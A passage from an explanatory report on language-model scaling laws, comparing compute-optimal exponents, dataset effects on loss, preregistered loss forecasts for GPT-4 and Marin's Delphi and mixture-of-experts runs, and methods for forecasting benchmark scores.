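The eight values average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.04. They exclude OpenAI's 0.73 because later researchers traced it to specific faults in OpenAI's experiment. DeepMind's figure comes from its IsoFLOP experiment, and Porian and colleagues' figures come from their fully tuned runs.

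Errors alone could produce a spread this large. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their exponent at 0.018, but they had 240 runs and fitted the full formula. In simulations by Czech and colleagues, fitting parabolas gave exponents with about eight times the variance, even when the tested sizes were perfectly centered. That would raise the standard error to about 0.05, and five of the eight values come from parabolas. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in number of runs and noise level.

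Analysts can also get different exponents from the same runs. DeepMind's original fit of the full formula gave 0.46, and the refit gave 0.51. Czech and colleagues used only the runs below 10²¹ FLOPs and got between 0.56 and 0.57, depending on how they measured the errors. For Meta's runs, the parabolas give 0.46 and the full formula gives about 0.49.

The results on OpenWebText2 weaken DeepSeek's conclusion about data quality. DeepSeek and Porian et al. both used this corpus, yet their exponents differ by 0.06, almost half the range DeepSeek found across its three corpora. Differences in training text cannot explain this gap. Porian et al. found that exponents differed by only 0.02 between their two corpora.

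The same team made all three of DeepSeek's measurements, so if its counting method or choice of model sizes pushed every exponent in the same direction, the differences between corpora would still be roughly right. This makes DeepSeek's result better evidence than a comparison between two companies that the training data affects how compute should be split between model size and number of tokens. The result still needs to be repeated with a known uncertainty for each exponent.

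Architecture may matter as well. In the same table of published exponents, the Ai2 study lists 0.458 for a standard transformer, 0.492 for the hybrid model and 0.554 for a model that replaces all its attention layers. Errors could account for these differences too, though the exponent rises with the share of attention layers replaced.

Outside ordinary text models, the evidence does not support a single constant. The table lists 0.367 for a model of audio and text, 0.361 for one that combines images and text in a sparse architecture, and 0.776 for a protein model that learns by filling in gaps. Values this far from 0.5 are unlikely to be due to random error. Most plausibly, the exponent does depend on the recipe, but the recipes for standard text models are similar enough to keep it close to 0.5, with real differences too small for most published experiments to detect. A developer with a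 new text model can reasonably start by increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, and has reason to be wary of three-digit exponents given without an error range.

### Loss curves on different training data

The evidence that recipes matter is much stronger for loss and benchmark scores than for the best split. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the training text in the recipe. As part of Marin, a project that develops language models in public, they trained 85 models on each of three corpora, at budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with synthetic rewrites of them.

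For all three training corpora, loss on MMLU questions fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, but the lines differed in height and slope. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, models trained on CommonPile had 29 percent higher loss on the humanities than on science and mathematics, and at 10²⁰ the gap was within 5 percent. With DCLM Baseline, the gap shrank only from 21 to 12 percent. Held and colleagues link this difference to the documents in each corpus, since CommonPile has more of the legal and academic writing that the humanities questions draw on.

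Even within a single set of models, the scaling exponent depends on the test text. In the Nemotron-CC models, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss on science and mathematics from 2.45 to 1.56 and loss on the humanities from 3.16 to 1.61. Fitting a power law without an irreducible loss gives exponents of about 0.10 and 0.15, respectively. The rate of improvement a developer reports therefore depends partly on the test text it chose.

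Some patterns held across corpora. Held and colleagues also measured loss on written English from ten countries or regions. Loss fell everywhere, but it fell faster for varieties of English with more speakers online, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.84 for all three corpora. As models grew, the gap in loss relative to American English widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English and narrowed for Canadian English.

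Marin's models are also well suited to testing DeepSeek's claim about data quality, because anyone can download them and estimate the best split for each corpus. However, they cover only a hundredfold range of compute, which is narrow, and the team set the learning rate by a general rule instead of tuning it for each corpus. Held and colleagues also acknowledge that small models trained on a lot of text probably had poor settings. They do not expect those models to be near the best split, but poor results on one side of an IsoFLOP curve can still shift the fitted parabola.

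OpenAI released its CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, but kept their training data private. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning*, Cherti and colleagues (2023) compared them with models that had the same architectures and similar training recipes but were trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection. Performance followed power laws on several tasks, but the exponents differed between the OpenAI and LAION models.

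Models trained on OpenAI's data improved faster with compute at classifying images into categories they had not been specifically trained to recognize. According to the team's conference slides, models trained on LAION had the advantage at finding the right image for a caption. Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which is plausible given how much else was the same. But without access to OpenAI's data, outsiders cannot identify which feature of it is responsible, or run OpenAI's exact recipe on both datasets.

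When all the data is public, researchers can run controlled comparisons of scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws for two training methods and three open datasets, then checked the laws' predictions on runs left out of the fits. One dataset, DFN-1.4B, performed better than the other two, and the trends were consistent across classification, retrieval and image segmentation. In this work, the differences between the fitted laws are the result of interest because they show which data and training method make better use of additional compute.

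## Loss forecasts fixed before training: GPT-4 and Marin

Most of the scaling laws compared so far were fitted to runs that had already finished. A developer planning an expensive run wants to predict the result of training at a much larger scale than those runs. OpenAI and Marin both say they have made such predictions accurately. Marin published its forecasts before it knew the results, while OpenAI published its forecast and result together.

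### Why an advance forecast is a harder test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false. A good fit to the data is weak evidence if a false claim would have fit almost as easily.

By this standard, a curve fitted after training is often a weak test. The law L(C) = E + aC^(−b) has three adjustable constants, and fitting sets them to bring the curve close to every point, including the largest run. If the true relation has a different shape, the fitted constants hide part of the difference. For example, laws with and without the irreducible loss E fit the Cerebras-GPT losses about equally well, but their predictions differ by about 5 percent at 300 times the compute of the largest model, so a run of that size could show that one of them is wrong.

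The test is more severe the closer the forecast comes to the result. Suppose a scaling law is wrong, and the large run's loss is equally likely to fall anywhere within 2.5 percent of the forecast. The forecast would then come within 0.2 percent of the result by luck about 8 percent of the time, and within 1 percent about 40 percent of the time.

On Mayo's account, the date of a forecast doesn't matter in itself. An analyst who fits a law to the smaller runs and checks it once against the largest has carried out a fairly severe test, even if the largest run finished years ago. But an analyst who already knows the result can also try other formulas or drop runs that don't fit. If ten defensible fits each had an independent 10 percent chance of matching the result by luck, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one did. Fixing the forecast before training removes this freedom, and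 publishing it makes a failure harder to hide.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI could not afford to tune GPT-4 by repeated trials at full size, so it developed training methods meant to behave predictably as models grow. It trained much smaller models with the same methods and fitted this law to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative because loss falls as compute grows. Each small run used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI says the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error.

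Forecasting over such a distance is hard because the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the distance. If the exponent is off by 0.005, the predicted loss above c is off by about 3 percent after a 300-fold extrapolation and almost 5 percent after a 10,000-fold one.

To check OpenAI's account fully, an outsider would need:

- a dated copy of the forecast, to confirm that it came before the result
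- the final loss and relative compute of every small run, including any that OpenAI left out of the fit
- GPT-4's final loss as a number, to calculate the error
- the test text, or a trusted third party with access to it, to confirm the measurements
- the rules for changing the training settings with model size, to see whether GPT-4 really followed the same recipe as the small runs
- a record of any other loss forecasts for GPT-4, in case OpenAI reported only the one that succeeded

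In 2026, OpenAI gave a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, but calculating the forecast error also requires the loss OpenAI had forecast.

OpenAI's plot does allow a partial check. It shows each run's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which changes the constant a but not b, c or the predicted loss. A reader could recover the points from the plot, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's, and repeat the fit. This would check OpenAI's arithmetic, but not when it made the forecast or whether the plot shows all the small runs.

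In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Marin has since made such forecasts in public.

### Delphi, step by step

In May 2026, Marin released Delphi, a model suite inspired by Pythia but built to test a scaling law. Marin first wrote one recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete set of model dimensions and training settings. The models use the architecture of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 models and were trained on a public mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. Their proportions barely change with size, with a ratio of width to number of layers of 101 at 6.7 billion parameters and 105 at 25 billion.

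The recipe also has to adjust the learning rate, because a rate that suits a short run can be too high for a long one. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* and found that longer training requires a lower rate. Marin multiplies a reference rate by

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Ten times as much text therefore halves the learning rate. For the largest Delphi model, this correction alone reduces the rate to 19 percent of the reference value. Other rules adjust the settings to the size of the model.

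Marin's optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value. It therefore doesn't need weight decay, a common setting that gradually shrinks the weights, so Marin has one fewer setting to get wrong as models grow. Porian and colleagues had found that losses from poorly tuned runs extrapolate badly, and Delphi's rules are meant to prevent this.

Marin then ran IsoFLOP experiments, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Some of these models are deliberately far from the best split of compute between model size and training data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Formulas that other teams fitted to DeepMind's data suggest that its loss is 4 to 5 percent higher than it would be with the best split at the same compute budget.

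Marin fitted its scaling law to runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and published a loss forecast for a run at 10²³ FLOPs. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

If Delphi's loss fell with compute about as fast as Cerebras-GPT's, it dropped by about 27 percent over the 300-fold extrapolation. A forecast error of 0.2 percent is less than a hundredth of that drop, and is equivalent to changing compute by only about 4 percent. This accuracy may be partly luck, since the error is smaller than the 0.35 percent random variation that Dey and colleagues found in much smaller models. Marin trained its held-out models, at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, with several random seeds and released them, so outsiders can measure the random variation at these scales.

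Outsiders can also change the fit. Marin published the data behind its plots, with a link to each run's training log. An interactive page, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, covers a later stage in which Delphi models train on selected text. Readers can remove the largest of the small runs used in its fits and see the predictions for the held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs get worse.

The Delphi forecast applies to models trained with a near-optimal split of compute between model size and training data. For heavily used models, Marin recommends considering a smaller model trained for longer. Forecasting the loss of such a model also requires knowing how much the loss rises as the split moves away from the optimum.

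### Recipes that failed

Marin's earlier runs were much less predictable. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model using most of the recipe that had worked at 8 billion, planning to make changes as problems appeared. The loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team had chosen the settings with little testing and needed "much surgery" to finish the run. The main repair was to normalize two quantities that attention layers compare, which Delphi's recipe does from the start. Because the team abandoned the original 32-billion-parameter recipe partway through, the run could not have tested a loss forecast for it.

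Small runs can also look healthy when a recipe is close to failing. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes a small model that used AdamH for all its weights, including the embeddings. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in the embeddings' gradient, which determines how training adjusts them, was about 6 times the median. Raising the embeddings' learning rate by 20 percent increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40 percent produced a spike of about 700 times. Marin then stopped using AdamH for the embeddings.

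Another fault appeared only after long training. In models trained on a lot of text for their size, the loss rose uncontrollably without a small penalty to keep the model's output scores from growing too large. A smooth curve fitted to shorter runs would not have revealed this. A forecast is valid only if the large run stays stable, and Marin had to test that separately.

### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

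Marin next made forecasts for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's first large model of this kind has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Because training compute depends mainly on the parameters used for each token, training it on 1 trillion tokens took about 10²³ FLOPs, the same as Delphi's largest run.

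*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. Liang, one of Marin's founders, posted in May 2026 that the run had started about a month earlier and that its loss was lower than forecast. In Marin's own record, Hall, the other founder, writes that the final loss was within 1 percent of the preregistered prediction. If both accounts are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

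An error of 1 percent is significant because, at the Cerebras-GPT rate, lowering the loss by that much takes about 20 percent more compute. Delphi's error of 0.2 percent is therefore much more impressive, although the mixture-of-experts forecast had the added difficulty of a new architecture.

Hall credits the new recipe with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi's, of which Marin realized 3.6 times on the chips it used. If loss falls at the Cerebras-GPT rate, a 6.7-fold gain in efficiency lowers it by about 10 percent. A loss forecast based on Delphi's constants would have been far too high for the new model, so a new recipe needs new small runs even when the forecast for the previous recipe succeeded.

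Marin also trained Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, on 10 trillion tokens. Dial reports that Snowball also finished within 1 percent of its loss target, without spikes. It trained on about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, which suggests that forecasts can work at ratios far from that of Delphi's largest run. But Snowball's training mixture contained more code, which is easier to predict than most prose, so its loss is not directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

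### When the result beats the forecast

In a test of a scaling law, a loss 1 percent below the forecast is as much of an error as a loss 1 percent above it, even though developers usually welcome a lower loss. If only a higher loss counts as failure, a team can pass by publishing a cautiously high forecast, which makes the test less severe.

Marin's largest run raises this problem. It trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule, applied to the active parameters, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 25 times Delphi's largest run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a forecast of the model's performance on Paloma, a standard language modeling benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, called the forecast "a lower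 bound on performance" because the team intended to keep improving the model during training.

By the time pretraining ended on November 5, 2026, the Marin team had updated the data mixture, later moved to a second mixture, and lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Such changes may well produce a better model, but they also mean that a loss below the original forecast could come from the changes, from a scaling law that predicted too high a loss, or from both. Publishing a revised forecast before each change would help separate these explanations, as would testing the same changes in small runs.

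*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin assembled its pretraining text from 152 open datasets and used about 1,000 small experiments to choose how often to sample each part. The list of sources, the processing code and the experiments' results are public, so another team could measure how much changing the data mixture affects the loss at small scale.

Whether a better result is welcome also depends on what the forecast is for. If a developer is using it to decide whether a run is worth its cost, the main risk is that the model turns out worse than expected. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives safety as another reason to predict future capabilities. A model that is much better than expected is more worrying for safety, because the developer may not have prepared for what it can do.

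An error range would make misses in either direction easier to judge. Beating a forecast by 1 percent is unremarkable if the team expected an error of 2 percent, but it suggests a problem with the law if the team expected 0.2 percent. Standard confidence intervals are not reliable enough for this. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that these intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when a law is extrapolated beyond the compute range of its data. Calculating these intervals requires assuming that the formula is correct, which is one of the things an extrapolation is supposed to test.

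### What Delphi implies about GPT-4

Delphi is the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's forecast, but the two differ in both difficulty and documentation:

| | GPT-4 | Delphi's largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation factor | At least 10,000 | About 300 |
| Date of forecast | Shortly after training began, according to OpenAI | Before the final loss was known |
| Publication of forecast | Together with the result, in 2023 | Before the result |
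| Training data | Unpublished | Public, with code to rebuild the mixture |
| Training code | Unpublished | Public |
| Small runs | Points on a plot | Released models and training logs |
| Reported error | No figure | Within 0.2 percent |

Delphi makes the kind of claim OpenAI made about GPT-4 more credible. A small open team forecast the loss of a run hundreds of times larger than those in its fit, using public data and its own code, so the result can't be due to a peculiarity of OpenAI's private text or software. Before Delphi, it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could forecast loss so accurately for a run so much larger than the fitted ones. The open evidence from around the time of GPT-4 was much weaker, since the Cerebras-GPT forecast for its 13-billion-parameter model covered less than a fourfold increase in compute.

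Marin's result gives only limited support to OpenAI's forecast because Marin extrapolated by a smaller factor. To match OpenAI's factor of 10,000, Marin would have had to predict its run at 10²³ FLOPs from runs of no more than 10¹⁹. Its experiments began at 3 × 10¹⁸, so the fit would have covered only about a threefold range of compute. Marin also had newer methods for keeping settings consistent across model sizes, so its success in 2026 does not show that OpenAI's earlier methods worked as well.

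Dial writes that preregistering a forecast means something only if the team launches an architecture it expects to scale predictably. Marin preferred designs close to those that had already trained smoothly, and accepted a substantially different one only if it offered a larger benefit. Its record therefore shows that a team can make loss predictable by designing for it, but not that every competent recipe is predictable. This is still relevant to GPT-4, because OpenAI says it designed its training methods with the same aim.

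Delphi can't show how accurate OpenAI's forecast was. A point can appear to lie on a line even when it is a percent or so off. If OpenAI published a dated forecast, the numerical losses and each run's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, outsiders could repeat the fit and calculate the error. That would settle much of the question without revealing GPT-4's size or total compute.

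## Forecasting benchmark scores from small models

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2 percent, but a loss forecast does not show how many mathematics problems the model will solve. In open studies, forecasts of benchmark scores are often within a few percentage points of the actual score when the small models already do better than guessing, but ordinary forecasts can miss badly when the small models fail almost completely.

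### Why a lower loss can give a worse answer

On a test with four choices per question, a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. If every small model scores about 25 percent, there is no trend to extrapolate. Small improvements are also hard to detect, because on a test of 1,000 questions a model that guesses will usually score between 22 and 28 percent.

Problems with many steps make progress look even more sudden. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a mathematics problem right. If it gets each step right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it solves 0.6 percent of such problems. With probability 0.8 it solves 11 percent, and with 0.9 it solves 35 percent.

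Multiple-choice tests have a further complication. Testing software often compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, but accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Here is an invented example with three models and one question:

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Loss on correct answer | Correct answer's share of the four | Result |
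|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 3.91 | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 6% | 7%, 1%, 1% | 2.81 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 18% | 4%, 1%, 1% | 1.71 | 75% | Right |

The rest of the probability goes to text that is not among the choices. The correct answer becomes three times as probable with each larger model, so its loss falls by the same amount each time. The medium model still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer has grown even faster.

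In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how strongly models' scores on each benchmark question correlated with training compute. They used five open model families, including Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo. On ARC Challenge, the school science test that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. That fell to about 40 percent of the questions when the score was the correct answer's probability as a share of the total for all the listed choices. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

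These figures describe single questions, but a developer usually wants to forecast the average score over a whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging does not remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes accuracy only if one of them competes with the correct answer. They do not settle how much modeling the wrong answers as well would improve a forecast.

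### The two-step method

To avoid extrapolating accuracy directly, many forecasters first predict the loss on the correct answers, which falls smoothly even while accuracy is at chance level. They then convert that loss into accuracy with a second curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, took the first step with DeepMind's formula, which predicts loss from model size and training text. Here the loss, L, is the loss on the correct answers, measured per byte of text. The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

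accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Accuracy is about b when loss is very high, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets its steepness. Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative.

An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy most in the middle of the S-shaped curve, so accuracy is easiest to forecast near the two ends. Suppose b is 0.25, a is 0.75 and k is −8. If the true loss is at the midpoint, overestimating it by 0.05 lowers the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points. If the true loss is 0.5 above the midpoint, where the model does little better than guessing, the same error changes the prediction by less than half a point.

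Meta used the two-step method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model. In the first step, it extrapolated the loss on the correct answers to 3,800 times the compute of its largest experiment, which Meta describes as four orders of magnitude. The second step, which converts that loss into accuracy, also used data from Meta's finished Llama 2 models. The largest of these took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the second step had to extrapolate over only about a 45-fold increase in compute. According to Meta, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

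Meta's result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. GPT-4 had already answered 96 percent of the ARC Challenge questions correctly, so a model of similar ability was likely to score near the top of the S-shaped curve, where an error in the predicted loss has little effect on the predicted score. Meta also showed the forecast for only this benchmark and published it together with the result.

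### The OLMo ladder

The test by Bhagia and colleagues covers more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used these models to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder used less than 1 percent of the compute of the two larger models. By the 6ND rule, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much.

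The errors below are percentages of the actual score:

| Task | Error for the 7-billion model | Error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
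| ARC Easy (school science) | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9% | 17.5% |

For the first four tasks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta reported success. One good forecast on a benchmark therefore does not show that the method is reliable there.

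A score forecast can also be close even when the loss forecast is inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model's predicted loss was off by 18.5 percent, but its predicted score was off by only 4.7 percent.

Forecasting is difficult partly because the forecaster has to choose the right loss for each task before seeing the result. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on the correct answers with ordinary loss on web text, the prediction error on ARC Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.9 to 1.4 percent, but the prediction error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent.

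The team found that score forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be less accurate on tasks where one small model's answer loss fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, the correlation between this fluctuation and the forecast error was 0.82. A developer can therefore identify some of the unreliable forecasts before training the large model.

The MMLU forecast is less relevant to advertised scores because it used a different question format. Bhagia and colleagues had the models score each answer separately, without the alternatives in the prompt. OpenAI gave GPT-4 all the answers and asked for a letter. Models need several billion parameters to pick the right letter more often than chance, so the small models in the ladder provided no useful data for forecasting such a score.

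### Borrowing other developers' models

The small Delphi models had the same problem. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one of these models, describes two-step forecasts of MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Marin had to fit the step from loss to accuracy on models from outside the suite because the smaller Delphi models scored at chance level, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026).

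This works only if Delphi and the outside models have the same accuracy at the same loss. Meta made a similar assumption when it used Llama 2 models, which had different training data and a different way of dividing text into tokens.

The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, settings and architecture. But the finding applies only when the models were trained on the same data, a condition neither Meta nor Marin met. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on other tasks. An accurate loss forecast may therefore not produce an accurate benchmark forecast when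 the conversion from loss to accuracy comes from another model family.

### Forecasting accuracy in one step

Any two-step forecast can suffer from errors in both steps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to avoid this by relating accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. As compute (C) grows, the right side shrinks and Q approaches 1. For example, enough extra compute to halve the right side raises Q from 0.5 to 0.71.

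The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For larger runs left out of the fit, the average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. The team also found that the direct law extrapolated better than the two-step method on its data.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step. But the two teams used different formulas, and Apple's forecasting problem was easier. Its held-out runs used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law, and all the runs in this test had about 20 tokens per parameter. The Apple team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Its law is therefore useful for modest extrapolations on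 tasks that small models can partly do, but the comparison does not show which method is better for larger extrapolations.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI also used a direct law. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law was:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

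The pass rate is the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds. OpenAI says it registered the forecasts before training finished and used only information from before training began.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates left out the problems that would have been hardest to predict. The method used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI could include only problems that the smaller models solved at least once in many attempts. It also set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a plot for the third-easiest group, on which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

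The forecast quantity also differs from the usual score because it averages the logarithms of the pass rates on each problem, not the pass rates themselves. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Its average pass rate is 50 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30 percent. A model that solves both problems 30 percent of the time has the same average logarithm, but its average pass rate is only 30 percent. OpenAI therefore did not forecast the 67 percent that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval as a whole.

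Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on Pythia by trying to forecast the finished 12-billion-parameter model's GSM8K pass rate from checkpoints that took less compute. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and even then the logarithm of the pass rate was typically off by about 10 percent. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true pass rate of 2 percent would be 1.4 or 3 percent.

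OpenAI's extrapolation was ten times as long, but that does not make its result implausible, because Pythia is a poor test case. Pythia models are weak at mathematics, and the team had to use saved states from the middle of training runs in place of finished small models. OpenAI, by contrast, designed its training methods for predictability and chose problems its small models sometimes solved.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

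### Predicting one score from others

Outsiders cannot relate GPT-4's scores to its compute, because OpenAI did not publish it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used scores on standard benchmarks instead of compute. They found that three numbers per model account for about 97 percent of the variation in those scores across 77 public models. The first number, which resembles general ability, accounts for nearly 80 percent. Within a model family, these numbers rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others.

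The team then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the three numbers into a score on a harder task. For two tests of models working as agents, which take actions over many rounds, it held out the top tenth of models and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's score on both tests, although GPT-4 scored more than 10 points higher than the models used in the fit.

The result shows that agent performance was closely related to simpler abilities. The method uses GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming as inputs, so nobody could have used it to forecast GPT-4's abilities before training. A developer could use forecasts of the simpler scores as inputs instead, but the prediction would then have the errors of both the forecasts and the method.

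Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published their fitted laws in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. The laws accurately predicted these models' performance on four tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Predictions based on compute alone were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

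### Attainable scores at a given compute

Compute may be more useful for predicting how well the best models can do than for predicting any particular model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of open-weight models, including models that developers had trained further after pretraining. They estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. For 10²⁴ FLOPs, they got these values:

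| Benchmark | Attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Rising |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of the next period's models scoring below a curve fitted to one period's models was within 2 percentage points of 98 percent. It does not mean that the curve predicts an individual model's score to within 2 points. Averaged over all six tasks, the error in this share was 2.2 points. A fixed score that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped somewhat. The team tested the curves only within the range of compute already covered, so the results show that the curves were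 stable over time, not that they extrapolate to larger models.

Such a curve can quickly go out of date, as the mathematics scores show. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, compared with a rise from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. A forecast based only on pretraining compute or model size would have missed most of the improvement in mathematics.

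### How many tasks scale predictably

In most studies that report successful forecasts, the researchers chose the tasks themselves. Gadre and colleagues (2024) used a broader sample, relating loss to performance on 46 tasks with a testbed of 104 models. They forecast the average error over many tasks, which follows a clearer trend than error on single tasks. Bhagia and colleagues point out that Gadre's team also used small models with at least 5 percent of the target model's compute.

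Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined each of the same 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The 39 percent figure depends on a strict definition of predictability. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden jumps as irregular, though an S-shaped curve might fit some of them. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a given task will follow a simple law, but it does not show that the other 61 percent of tasks are impossible to forecast.

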